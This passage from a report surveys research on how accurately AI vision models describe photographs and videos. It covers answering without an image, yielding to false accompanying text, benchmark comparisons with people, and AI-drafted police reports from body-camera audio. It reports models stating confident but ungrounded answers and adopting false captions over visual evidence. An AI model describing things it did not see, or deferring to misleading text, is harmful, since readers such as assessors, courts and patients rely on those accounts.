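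### Training and its remedies

Why would a model trained on pictures answer without them? Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the usual method of training. The model receives an image, a question and the correct answer, and incurs a penalty that grows as the probability it gave to that answer falls. They prove that if a model makes the best possible use of the question but ignores the image, its average penalty exceeds that of an ideal model by

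I(answer; image | question)

which is the information that the image adds for somebody who already knows the question. Suppose that the question is how many legs a dog has and that the answer is "four" in 99 of every 100 training examples. The image then adds at most 0.08 bits per question, so a model loses almost nothing by ignoring it. If the question is about a traffic light that is equally often red or green, ignoring the image costs a full bit.

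According to Ahmed and colleagues, ordinary training data also lack questions with a missing or mismatched image, so training never penalizes the model for answering one. They suggest that the model answers as if it had received whatever image would be likely given the question. For medical questions, the likely image is one of a disease, because people tend to publish medical images that show something noteworthy. This is a plausible account of the standard training method, but commercial developers don't publish enough about their training to show how well it fits their models.

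One remedy is to compare the image with the question before releasing an answer. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) assembled about 19,000 cases, split equally among four kinds of image: the right one, a wrong one of the same kind (such as another patient's X-ray), one of a different kind, and a black one. The 14 models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, answered despite an unsuitable image in 57–75% of all cases. Since only three-quarters of the cases had an unsuitable image, the models answered 76–100% of those.

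Their detector uses a separate network to measure how closely parts of the image match the words of the question, and combines this with other signals, including the model's judgement of whether the image is relevant. It reduced the share of unsuitable images that the model answered questions about to 8–10%, and increased processing time by about 6%.

The other remedy is to train the model to decline to answer. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models on questions that each appeared four times, once with the right image, once with a black one and once with each of two kinds of wrong image. For the last three, the correct response was to decline. On new questions with unsuitable images, the share of mirages fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Black images no longer produced any, and the remaining mirages came mainly from wrong images of the same kind as the right one. For the assessor, that would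 be a photograph of a different junction, which is a more likely mix-up than a black image.

The training also made the models decline some questions even when they had the right image. When the researchers trained one model four times from different random starting points, the share of valid questions it declined ranged from 3.5% to 25%. A developer would have to test the model after each training run before relying on it.

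### Text that comes with the picture

Photographs often come with text. The assessor, for example, might upload hers with the driver's statement that his light was green. In *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, Lai and Huang (2026) studied how such text affects a model's answers. They paired each of 499 pictures of odd scenes with a false sentence describing what one would normally expect to see. GPT-5.1 answered 26% of the questions correctly from the picture alone and only 8% with the false sentence, even with instructions to prioritize the picture. Lai and Huang call this failure *contextual sycophancy*.

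Changing the order largely prevented this in GPT-5.1. The model first described the picture without having the sentence, then compared its description with the sentence and answered the question. Accuracy rose to 84%. Part of the gain came from splitting the task in two, because accuracy rose to 64% even when the model had the sentence in both steps. Withholding the sentence from the first step added the other 20 points.

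Other models behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, answered 9% of the questions correctly from the picture alone and 52% with the false sentence. Even a false sentence may have directed it to the relevant part of the scene. Results also depended on which model wrote the sentences. Google's Gemini wrote the originals. When OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote new ones for 100 of the pictures, GPT-5.1 got 68% right with the false sentence. So the 8% figure is a poor guide to how often a driver's statement would mislead a model.

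Still, the assessor loses little by asking the model to describe the photograph before giving it the statement. This two-step method improved accuracy on the original false sentences for five of the six models and reduced it for one, compared with giving the model the photograph and statement together.

### Repeating the question with a different picture

A reader cannot tell from the wording of a description whether it came from the photograph, from an expectation or from the driver's statement. The model generates all three the same way, one probable token after another, and they can be equally fluent and specific. Asadi and colleagues found no noticeable difference between the descriptions models gave with and without an image, including those in the reasoning that some models display before they answer.

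A model's stated confidence is also a poor guide to whether its answer is right. When Vo and colleagues asked two models how confident they were in their answers about the altered pictures, the average was 91%, but only 18% of the answers were right. The models gave the same answer about 93% of the time when the researchers repeated a question, so asking for a second description is not a reliable way to check the first.

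Changing the image is more informative than repeating the question with the same one. Asadi and colleagues recommend testing models with the image removed, and swapping in a different image is a stricter test. To test the answer "red", the assessor would send an identical question with three different images. She would start a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones, and repeat each version a few times because the model chooses tokens partly at random.

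| Image | Expected answer if the model uses the image | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The original photograph | Red | The colour varies between attempts |
| A black image of the same size | There is no junction to see | Any colour |
| A similar junction with a green light | Green | Red |

The swapped image must have a different correct answer, since she would learn nothing from a second red light. It should also resemble the original as closely as possible, because a model that identifies only the general type of scene would pass if she swapped the junction for a beach. The strictest test uses a copy of the original photograph with only the colour of the light changed.

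A model that names a colour for the black image has answered without evidence, but it may still have used the photograph when it had one. A model that recognizes a black image may still answer from expectation when there is something to see, as the models did with the five-legged animals. The swapped image is a better test of whether the model uses the photograph. But even if the answer changes from "red" to "green" as it should, the model could have described the wrong signal in the original, such as the one for pedestrians. The test can show that an answer depends on the image, but somebody has to look at the photograph to find out whether the answer is correct.

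Developers can automate such comparisons. Asadi and colleagues report that in a companion study of heart imaging, a system that compared its models' answers to original and altered inputs eliminated mirages without losing diagnostic accuracy. A reader who has only the finished description can't run this test, because it requires the photograph, the original question and access to the model that answered it.

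## How model descriptions score against human ones

An assessor who has only the finished text can't test the model that wrote it, but she can find out how models generally compare with people. Grouping the results by what the reader wants to know removes most of the apparent conflict between them. One team, for example, found in 2026 that recent models describe a scene about as well as the best of 20 human volunteers, while another found that a leading model makes about twenty times as many recognition mistakes as people do.

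### One sentence about a scene

*Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (Murlidaran and Eckstein, 2026) provides the best evidence that model descriptions score as well as human ones. The study tested nine models, dating from 2017 to 2025, on 200 images. Half were mostly simple photographs from a standard collection, and half were film frames showing complicated social situations. Twenty people described each image, and 50 others voted for the descriptions that fitted best. The winning description became the reference text. The researchers then measured how closely the reference resembled each model's description and the four most popular and four least popular of the other human descriptions.

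To measure resemblance, they converted each text into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, as Rosenberg and colleagues did. They calculated the cosine similarity of two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. For descriptions by three of the older models, these scores agreed with individual people's ratings better than people's ratings agreed with each other.

The four older models did about as well as the least popular human descriptions on the simple photographs, and worse than them on the film frames. The five newer ones, which included GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, came close to the most popular human descriptions on both. For a frame of a boy getting a vaccination, the 2017 model wrote "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man", while a 2024 OpenAI model mentioned the injection and the boy's reaction to it. The film frames might have been in the newer models' training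 data, so the researchers also tried 100 images that nobody had posted online and got similar results.

They also sorted the models' mistakes into five types and calculated the average similarity to the reference when each type was present.

| Error | What the model does | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| None found | | 0.71 |
| Spatial dependence | Relies on different parts of the image from people | 0.56 |
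| Scene understanding | Recognizes a relevant object but doesn't mention it | 0.47 |
| Recognition | Mistakes one object for another | 0.41 |
| Detection | Fails to notice a relevant object | 0.41 |
| Hallucination | Mentions an object that isn't there | 0.38 |

The newer models made very few of these errors apart from spatial dependence. The researchers tested for spatial dependence by blacking out a third of the image at a time and comparing how much each blackout changed the model's description with how much it changed people's descriptions. With only three blackouts per image, some of the mismatches may be noise.

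This is good evidence that models can convey the gist of a scene. But the prompt encouraged them to leave things out by asking for one sentence and telling them to avoid objects that don't help explain the context. An object counted as relevant only if the reference sentence mentioned it. If the voters had chosen "A silver car has stopped beside a fallen bicycle" for the junction, leaving out the red light would not have counted as an error. Embedding scores are also not very sensitive to single words, so two long sentences that differ only in the colour of a light would probably score as very similar. Murlidaran and Eckstein warn against concluding that models match people on all perceptual tasks.

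### Which objects matter

Two describers can write equally good sentences about a picture and still focus on different things in it. To test this, Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, used an image generator to make 1,306 copies of 307 photographs, each with one object removed. They collected one-sentence descriptions of every version from 19 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and from 227 people, none of whom saw two versions of the same scene.

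If removing an object changes the descriptions a lot, the object mattered to the describer. The researchers call this *counterfactual semantic saliency*:

CSS(o) = 1 − average of cos(E(d), E(d′))

Here o is the object, d is a description of the original photograph, d′ is a description of the copy without the object, and E turns a description into an embedding. Each model wrote five descriptions of each version, so the average covers 25 pairs. Removing the bicycle from the junction would produce a high score for a model that writes the silver-car sentence. Removing the traffic light would produce a score near zero, because the model's sentence would barely change.

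The researchers then checked how often a model and a group of five people had the same highest-scoring object. The models agreed with the group in 57–65% of scenes, while a second group of five people agreed with it in 73%. Each scene had three to six candidates, so picking an object at random would have matched about 25% of the time. The models also agreed with people less than people agreed with each other on how to rank the remaining objects. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between rankings and is 1 when they are identical, was 0.37–0.51 between models and people and 0.58 between people.

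The models' descriptions depended more than people's on objects that were large, central or high in contrast, and less on whether a person was present. In one scene, people wrote about fishing equipment when the photograph included a fishing rod and "a bunch of trash" when it didn't. None of the 19 models treated the rod as the most important object. A white bird, which took up more of the picture, influenced their descriptions more. When the rod was missing, models could often still infer the fishing from other clues, and some described the rod as if it were there. A low score can therefore mean that a model overlooked an object, or that it guessed from the surroundings that the object was there.

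The gap between models and people is real but modest, since people themselves disagreed about the most important object in over a quarter of the scenes. An assessor who relied on a volunteer instead of the model would still not always get the fact she needed. But she has more reason to worry about the traffic light than the car, because models tend to underweight small objects near the edge of a photograph.

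### Answering questions from the text alone

*CaptionQA* (2025) tests whether a description can replace an image more directly than the previous two experiments, neither of which asked anyone to use a description. A model describes an image, and a language model then answers multiple-choice questions about the image using only that description. The test has 33,027 questions about 657 images, or about 50 per image, so each description has to cover what many different readers might want to know.

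*Read Before You Use* (2026) reports a smaller test of the same kind, on AI systems that store what they have seen for later use. The researchers took 245 cases in which the stored material, including images, was sufficient to answer a question, and replaced the images with descriptions. The material was still fully sufficient in 60.8% of cases when GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and in 67.3% when Qwen3-VL-4B did. In one failure, the descriptions covered a whiteboard but didn't mention that some of its dates were crossed out, which the question depended on. Both models are small, and a better one would probably lose less information.

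### Reading, counting and recognizing

For stronger models, *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues, 2026) offers the broadest comparison. It tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and five other leading models on 55 benchmarks in September 2026. The table gives some of the tasks that also had a human score.

| Task | GPT-6 Astra | Other five models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text | 98.1 | 93.8–97.5 | 98.0 |
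| Understanding documents and charts | 92.8 | 89.5–91.7 | 89.3 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 79.3–89.1 | 95.8 |
| Telling similar things apart | 86.1 | 64.0–77.0 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 69.6–80.3 | 94.0 |
| Recognition | 77.0 | 69.6–72.7 | 98.9 |
| Medical questions | 86.0 | 73.9–79.7 | 45.5 |
| Microscopy and pathology | 23.8 | 14.1–23.1 | 82.0 |

GPT-6 Astra read text as well as people and beat them on documents and charts, as all five of the other models did. But it got 23% of the recognition questions wrong, compared with 1.1% for people, and it made almost three times as many counting mistakes as people did.

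Rasheed and colleagues took the human scores from earlier reports on the benchmarks instead of testing people themselves. Those people may have had more or less time than the models, and their expertise may have differed greatly between tasks. A gap of one or two points therefore means little, but a gap of 22 points is hard to explain by these differences.

*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compares models and people under better-matched conditions, although on a narrow task. Both saw the same four labelled examples and then judged portraits one at a time. In June 2026, the best of 14 models did about as well as people in their twenties and thirties. Models released over the following month did better than that age group. But the June models' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they were right, and the visual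 clues they cited matched their verdicts better than they matched the correct answers. When asked to explain itself, such a model may give a persuasive list of clues for a wrong answer.

Scores also vary widely with the choice of pictures. No model got more than 60% on counting objects in images in *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Low scores were likely because the researchers had asked students in October 2025 for questions that people find easy but the chatbots of the time got wrong, and then removed those that models solved easily. The models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are also older than GPT-6 Astra. The result shows that a strong model can still fail on pictures that look easy, but not how often a reader will come across such pictures.

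Even for reading text, the 98.1 is not conclusive. On samples that the computer-vision company Roboflow (2026) describes as real-world, GPT-6 Astra scored 77.8% for reading text and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 72.9%. Roboflow has no human score for these samples, so some may be hard for anyone to read.

None of these comparisons with people includes Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which are newer. Google's Gemini 4 Argon led Roboflow's October 2026 ranking of 65 models with 87.5% across five visual tasks, but the ranking has no human score for comparison.

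### One defect out of two

*MarrBench* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 4 Argon on harder visual work. The model looks at an image, zooming in up to a limit, and writes a program that draws the answer, such as a map of all the cracks in a surface. The program is in effect a description of the image written in code. The researchers run it on a computer that doesn't have the image, so the drawing can contain only what the model put into the program.

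Gemini 4 Argon scored 65.2 out of 100 over 54 tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both scored 60.2. The margins of error overlap too much to rank the three. All ten models in the study scored 14 to 36 points higher on getting the broad content right than on drawing it accurately. Some of this gap may come from writing the program rather than from seeing the image, and the researchers could not separate the two. They also had no human score to compare the models with.

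In one task, the models had to mark the defects on a photograph of a circuit board, which had a thin trace and a blob of solder joining parts that should be separate. Gemini 4 Argon found both defects. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol marked the solder but missed the trace. A repairer who read "The board has a solder bridge" could confirm it by looking at the board, and might then fix the solder and send the board out with the thin trace still on it.

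Gemini 4 Argon examined 70 views of the board and Claude Opus 5.5 examined 7, which may explain part of the difference. Qwen3.8-Max also found both defects, although it scored only 37.8 on the full benchmark. Each model had one attempt at a single board, so this result doesn't show that Qwen is better at inspection. But it does show that a model with a higher overall score won't necessarily do better on a given picture.

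### When one error spoils the description

Most scores are averages, so a description can score well despite a serious mistake. If a description of the junction gets nine facts right but calls the red light green, the assessor can't rely on it even though it scores 90%.

Wei, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *PerceptionRubrics*, use a *gated* score to deal with this. For each of 1,038 detailed images, they have a list of about four essential facts and six details that models often get wrong. Let each m be 1 if the description gets an essential fact right and 0 if it doesn't, and let each e do the same for a detail. With j essential facts and k details,

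G = m₁ × m₂ × … × mⱼ

S = G × (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₖ) / k

The gate G is 0 if the description gets any essential fact wrong or leaves one out, and the whole description then scores 0. Otherwise, the score S is the share of details the description gets right. Suppose the junction has four essential facts, including the red light, and six details.

| Description | Essential facts right | Details right | Ordinary average | Gated score |
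|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has the light red, misses half the details | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 70% | 50% |
| Has the light green, gets everything else right | 3 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 90% | 0% |

The description that would mislead the assessor gets the higher ordinary average, while the other gets the higher gated score. The silver-car sentence would also score 0 because it leaves out the light. Methods that only check the statements a description contains would miss that omission. The gated score catches it only if someone put the light on the list of essential facts, and a person who made the list for a different purpose might not have.

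The best of the 25 models, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, averaged 70.07%. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 69.88%, GPT-5.5 scored 55%, and GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 13%. Seed-2.0-Lite did better on natural scenes (79%) than on screenshots of software and websites (59%). Models got most individual facts right but were much less likely to get every essential fact about an image right.

The 70% score could be too high or too low. Wei and colleagues based the lists on reference descriptions that three leading models wrote and revised together. People then checked the descriptions, but a list could still omit a fact that all three models missed if no checker noticed. The researchers also discarded images on which the three models could not agree, and these were probably among the harder images. However, they chose the details partly from mistakes that models had made, which lowers the scores. A language model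 did the marking, and replacing it with a more lenient one raised scores by about 6 points without changing the ranking of the three models tested this way. Nobody measured how well people would do, but they would also make mistakes if they tried to describe a crowded web page in 770 words, the average length of the reference descriptions.

Simple arithmetic shows how a model can be right about nearly every fact and still produce many flawed descriptions. If a description makes ten statements, each with a 97% chance of being correct, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are correct is

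0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74

so about one description in four contains at least one error.

| Chance that each statement is correct | 5 statements | 10 statements | 20 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 97% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Errors are not independent, because a model that mistakes the kind of junction will probably get several other things wrong too. This concentrates the errors in fewer descriptions. If a description makes ten statements, each with a 97% chance of being correct, the chance that all ten are correct ranges from 70%, if errors never occur together, to 97%, if they always do.

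The same arithmetic applies to people, but Rosenberg and colleagues found that they usually write less. If a person makes three statements about a photograph and a model makes twelve, and each statement has a 97% chance of being correct, the person's description will be free of errors 91% of the time and the model's 69% of the time. The longer description contains more wrong statements on average, but it may still be more useful because it also contains more correct ones.

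If an assessor needs only the colour of the light from a description containing ten statements, her risk is the chance that this one statement is wrong. The average error rate for all statements is a poor estimate of that chance, because models are much more reliable about some kinds of fact than others.

### Sorting the results by question

| What the reader wants to know | Example from the junction | How models compare with people |
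|---|---|---|
| Gist | Was there a collision? | About as good as popular human descriptions |
| Printed text | What is on the road sign? | Equal on standard tests, less certain on difficult samples |
| Small detail | Which lamp is lit? | Well below |
| Count | How many people were at the crossing? | Below |
| Measurement | How far past the line is the car? | Little direct comparison, but well below specialist software |
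| Expert reading | Does the cyclist's X-ray show a fracture? | Above on some medical questions, far below in pathology |

The gist is probably easy for a model to identify because many parts of the picture suggest it. A model that overlooks the bicycle's front wheel can still recognize a fallen bicycle from the frame, and if it overlooks the whole bicycle, it may still infer a collision from the people gathered around it. But only a few pixels show the colour of the light, and the rest of the picture may give no clue to it.

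Printed text is also small, but a reader can often work out a blurred letter from the rest of the word. The other characters on a number plate help much less. A model's score for reading ordinary words may therefore overstate how well it reads plates, so the assessor should check a registration number character by character.

Miscounting is one of the easier weaknesses to reduce. Rasheed and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra counted better with software tools that let it mark each object before adding them up. In their comparison, which also covered reading text, using tools raised the cost of a task by at most 20%. More step-by-step reasoning helped with some other tasks but could make them cost up to 13 times as much.

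Measurement is still difficult for the models. When the six models reconstructed a scene in 3D from several views, even the best had about 2.3 times the error of a specialist program. Rasheed and colleagues give no human score for this task, and people aren't very good at judging metres from a photograph either. If the distance past the stop line matters, the assessor needs an object of known size in the picture, or someone has to measure the distance at the scene.

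Someone checking a description should also be careful about asking for a clearer picture. Rasheed and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, working with an image generator, brighten a dark photograph of a bowling alley. The brightened version showed five pins instead of four and a different lane number. Anyone who checked a description against it would be comparing one model's output with another's.

The scores are most confusing for expert reading, where GPT-6 Astra is 40 points ahead of people on medical questions and 58 points behind them in pathology. The medical questions test knowledge as well as sight, and models can answer many questions of this kind without the image. In the pathology task, the model had to find cell nuclei in a microscope image and label each one by type. The score averages over the types, so rare ones count as much as common ones. Specialist software scored 57.1, which is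 below the human score of 82.0 but more than twice GPT-6 Astra's. Rasheed and colleagues observed that models could often locate the nuclei accurately but still label them as the wrong type. A patient looking at the slide could confirm that there were cells where the description put them, but she would need a pathologist to check the labels.

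## Summaries of video that use only part of the recording

Suppose a police officer was standing at the junction with his body camera running when the car hit the bicycle. Unlike the photograph, his recording could show whether the light turned red before or after the impact. But the assessor would probably read a summary of the recording, and the software that wrote the summary may have used only the sound, or only one frame in sixty.

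### Sound, frames or both

The simplest way to summarize a video is to use only the sound. Speech-recognition software transcribes it, and a language model summarizes the transcript. This can work well for a lecture, but it can miss visual details that people rarely mention aloud, such as the colour of a traffic light at a junction. Other systems take still frames at intervals and give them to a vision-language model as a series of images, with or without a transcript.

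In *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast from the research institute RTI International, data scientist Anthony Berghammer describes a more elaborate design for police reports. Software turns the speech into text and the video into images, picks out names, places and vehicles, and passes what it has extracted to a language model. The model that writes the report may therefore receive the word "bicycle" with no picture of the bicycle.

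When software samples frames, it can miss short events entirely. If it takes one frame every T seconds, the chance that at least one frame catches an event lasting d seconds is

d / T, up to a maximum of 1

If the software samples one frame every two seconds, an event lasting half a second has a 25% chance of appearing in the sample. A camera that records 30 frames a second captures the event in about 15 frames, but the software discards 59 of every 60.

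| Event at the junction | One frame every 5 seconds | Every 2 seconds | Every second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bicycle falls (0.5 seconds) | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| The driver glances at his phone (1 second) | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| The light shows amber (3 seconds) | 60% | 100% | 100% |

Sampled frames may show that two events happened without showing which came first. To establish the order, the software needs a frame from between them. If the light turned red half a second before the impact, sampling one frame every two seconds has only a 25% chance of capturing such a frame. Otherwise, one frame shows an amber light and an upright cyclist, and the next shows a red light and a fallen bicycle. Those two frames fit either order, so any order stated in the summary is a guess.

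As with the photograph, the assessor can't tell from the wording which parts of the recording a summary is based on. "The driver ran a red light" could come from the frames or from a bystander shouting it. If she had the file and access to the same software, she could adapt the test with swapped images by submitting the recording once without sound and once with the picture blacked out. With only the summary, she has to rely on the software maker's documentation.

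### From body camera to signed report

The best-documented police product is Draft One, a report-writing tool launched in 2024 by Axon, the largest supplier of body cameras to American police. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, investigated Draft One in 2025 and found that it processed only the audio, not the video.

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), dated 18 May, still describes Draft One that way and warns that a draft "cannot include information that was not spoken aloud". The August 2026 release notes for the company's evidence software list no change to Draft One (Axon, 2026). But the July notes describe a search tool, in early access, that finds weapons, vehicles and clothing in a case's images and videos.

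At least one rival claims to use the video images. Code Four, which about 165 agencies use, advertises that its reports draw on "audio, visual, and other meta data from each frame", according to SmarterArticles' *AI Police Reports and Fair Trials* (2026). This is the company's own description, and it doesn't establish how much of the visual content ends up in the report. A prosecutor in late 2026 may therefore receive one AI-drafted report based on sound and another based partly on images.

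With Draft One, an officer can request a draft five minutes after he stops recording. He selects one or more recordings, enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether he made an arrest, and chooses a length of between about 200 and 800 words. Based on the transcript, the software suggests details to add, which he can type, dictate or skip. Axon also advises officers to describe aloud what they see at the scene. The draft will omit a red light that nobody mentions, even if the camera recorded it clearly.

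Axon has instructed the model to leave a bracketed gap, marked "INSERT", where it lacks a necessary detail such as a suspect's height. The officer cannot submit the report while a gap remains, but can delete a gap instead of filling it. A gap makes an omission visible, but the model is unlikely to leave one for the colour of traffic lights if nobody mentions them in the transcript.

Departments can turn on further safeguards. One inserts absurd sentences that the officer has to remove, such as a claim that a spy network consisted of trained squirrels. Another requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words, although moving words counts as changing them. By default, Draft One will not write reports on felonies or arrests, but a department can lift this restriction.

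Finally, the officer types his name under a statement that he has reviewed the report and believes it accurately represents his recollection. In the standard wording, he doesn't state that he has watched the video. Checking the draft against his memory lets him add the light if he saw it, but it leaves the report dependent on what he noticed and still remembers.

In 2025, the first draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, so nobody could then establish which words came from the model. EFF quotes an Axon product manager who said the deletion was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches". Axon scheduled an option to keep first drafts for December 2025, but according to its guide, the option is off unless a department turns it on. When the option is on, the software saves the unedited draft, which an investigator could compare with the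 final report to see what the officer changed.

### An officer becomes a frog

In December 2025, an AI-written police report in Heber City, Utah, stated that an officer had turned into a frog. According to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026), the body camera had picked up dialogue from the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog*, which was playing at the scene. FOX 13, a local television station, reported that the department had used Draft One. The police kept using AI and added more review.

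A transcript records words without showing whether they came from a witness or a television. Readers will suspect a mistake when film dialogue leads a report to say that an officer became a frog, but dialogue from a crime drama might have passed for a suspect's threat. An invented example from SmarterArticles would be harder to notice. In it, a report says a suspect reached "into" his waistband when he reached "toward" it. The difference could affect whether a shooting was justified, and the audio alone would rarely show which he did.

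### Does it save time?

Vendors have claimed large time savings. An Axon press release in 2024 quoted an officer who said that colleagues testing Draft One spent 82% less time writing reports. By October 2026, Axon was claiming to halve the time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers’ reports* (2026). Code Four advertises an average time saving of 65%.

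*No Man's Hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest independent evidence, from a randomized trial with the police in Manchester, New Hampshire, where Barter worked. The researchers assigned 42 patrol officers to use Draft One and 43 to write reports as usual. Across 755 reports, Draft One made no significant difference to the time between opening a report and submitting it. A second analysis, of 6,084 reports over a full year, gave the same result.

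Reports in Manchester had previously taken an average of 55 minutes, so an 82% saving would have been about 45 minutes. The researchers designed the trial to detect a saving of 10 minutes, so it would almost certainly have detected one that large. It could have missed a saving of three or four minutes, especially because the recorded times included any interruptions. The trial tested the 2024 version of Draft One, and later versions may be faster.

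In the RTI International podcast, Ian Adams, the criminologist who led the trial, says that about half the officers nevertheless told the researchers that Draft One had saved them time. Adams thinks they were mistaken. Some may have been right, since an average of zero could mean that some officers saved time and others lost it. Either way, a police chief can't assume that the tool saves time just because officers like it. Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that Anchorage police tried Draft One for three months and decided not to keep it, under a headline saying that AI-written reports don't save time.

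### Are the reports any good?

In *A Good College Essay but a Bad Police Report* (2026), Adams and five colleagues asked 92 senior officers to judge the quality of 80 reports from a randomized trial. Officers had used Draft One for 20 of the reports. The reviewers were sergeants or above and had approved reports for an average of 21.8 years. They did not know which reports involved AI, and guessed no better than chance when asked.

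The reviewers gave 354 ratings. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower for accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Their ratings of overall quality did not differ reliably between the two groups, and they approved about 22% of the reports in each group. Text-analysis software rated the AI-assisted reports as more complex and harder to read.

The accuracy result is suggestive, but weaker than it first looks. Its p-value is 0.038, which means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time. But the researchers measured six aspects of quality. If these were independent, the probability that at least one would reach the usual threshold of 0.05 by luck would be

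1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26

The AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six. If each aspect were equally likely to favour either group, the probability that all six would point the same way is

2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.031

This calculation also assumes that the ratings for each aspect are independent, but a reviewer who dislikes a report will probably mark it down on several aspects at once. The ratings measure how accurate the reports seemed to experienced readers, so counting the actual errors would require comparing the reports with the recordings.

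Reviewers also rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, yet approved them as often as the others. The researchers attribute the missing information to using only the transcript, and conclude that supervisors' approval did not catch the omissions. A supervisor who reads only the report is in the same position as the insurance assessor with the sentence about the silver car.

Axon (2024) describes studies it ran before releasing Draft One, including a double-blind study of quality, whose measures included completeness, neutrality and objectivity, and two studies of racial bias. The bias studies found no statistically significant difference between races in mistakes, omissions or incriminating words. This does not show that no difference exists, and Axon had an interest in the outcome. Fair and Just Prosecution, a prosecutors' group, argues in *AI Generated Police Reports* (2025) that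 outsiders cannot assess the tool without published test results.

### Objections and replies

In September 2024, the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, announced it would not accept narratives written with AI. Its memo described a Draft One report that wrongly placed an officer at a scene, according to Criminal Legal News' *Generative Suspicion*. Daniel Clark, the chief deputy prosecutor, warned that some errors are "so small that they will be missed in review", a warning EFF (2024) quotes with approval. The office said it hoped to rely on such reports in the near future.

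EFF and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) oppose the technology altogether. EFF argues that an officer who lies in a report could blame the software, and that without the first draft nobody could prove otherwise. The ACLU worries that reading a draft could contaminate an officer's memory, and thinks no technical improvement can solve this. Adams also expects officers to remember less when they review a report instead of writing it. Unlike the ACLU, he would keep the tools, but have officers start with their own notes or outline and then edit every sentence the model produces from them.

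These objections matter because the police report is often the only official account of an incident. Ferguson (2025), in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports*, notes that the report influences decisions about detention, plea bargains and trial strategy. Many of these decisions are made before any trial where a lawyer could question the officer.

Axon replies that an officer must review, edit and approve every draft. One of its directors said that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save each version. EFF considers this a poor comparison because a word processor does not write the account that the officer edits.

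Mike Vranish, the police chief in Evanston, Wyoming, which is testing Code Four, says that a person has to verify everything and that a camera cannot smell alcohol on a driver's breath. Matt Gilmore, an Oklahoma City sergeant, told the Associated Press that his AI-written draft was "100% accurate" (Fortune, 2024).

Axon's most practical reply is that the officer can check the draft against the footage. The recording and its transcript appear beside the draft in one version of the software and in a sidebar he can open in another, so he can resolve a doubtful phrase by playing a few seconds of video. But he may have to watch much more to find what the draft leaves out. Gilmore's recording covered a search lasting nearly an hour, so replaying all of it would have taken longer than the 30 to 45 minutes he would normally have spent writing the report.

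When a department creates a new type of user account, Axon by default doesn't give it permission to view recordings. Until an administrator changes that setting, someone with such an account can read the transcript and generate a draft from it without being able to watch the video.

### Disclosure and first drafts in law

California has gone furthest of the states discussed here. Its law, SB 524, requires a disclosure on every page of an AI-generated police report, according to Fluent Nonsense's blog post *The Paperwork Revolution*. While SB 524 was still a bill, EFF reported that it would also require police to keep the first draft for as long as the final report. According to Axon's guide, the company added its retention option to support new legislation requiring agencies to keep original drafts. Bills often change before they pass, so a department would need to check the enacted text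 for its exact duties.

In August 2026, police in three Wyoming cities were testing AI for writing reports and examining evidence, according to Cowboy State Daily reporting summarized by SmarterArticles. No Wyoming law specifically required them to disclose the use of AI in a report or to keep the original draft. Utah legislators considered a disclosure requirement in 2025.

A defence lawyer can learn from a disclosure that a model helped to write the report, and she can use the first draft to separate the model's words from the officer's. But she would not learn from either that the model used only the audio. A label reading "drafted from the audio transcript; the software did not analyse the video" would give her a reason to check the video for things nobody said aloud.

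### Search answers that cite videos

AI search tools also summarize videos and often cite a video as evidence for a claim. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025) tested how often the cited video supports the claim. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, 2,109 questions about medicine, economics and general knowledge, and collected 11,943 claims that each cited one YouTube video.

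Three language models then judged every claim against the video's transcript, title, description and upload date. A claim counted as supported if it was a valid summary of that evidence. All three agreed on 87.7% of the claims, and each agreed with human annotators 80–95% of the time in two samples of about 100 claims.

| Judge | Unsupported claims, by subject | Most common fault among them |
|---|---|---|
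| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8–6.0% | Specific details absent from the evidence |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.7–6.5% | Specific details absent from the evidence |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2–18.7% | Overstatement |

The judges differed mainly over how much exaggeration to allow. They agreed that outright contradictions were a minority of unsupported claims (4–19%). More often, the answer added a detail, such as an exact date or a name, that the evidence did not contain. Such a detail may be true, but a viewer who follows the citation will not find it in the video.

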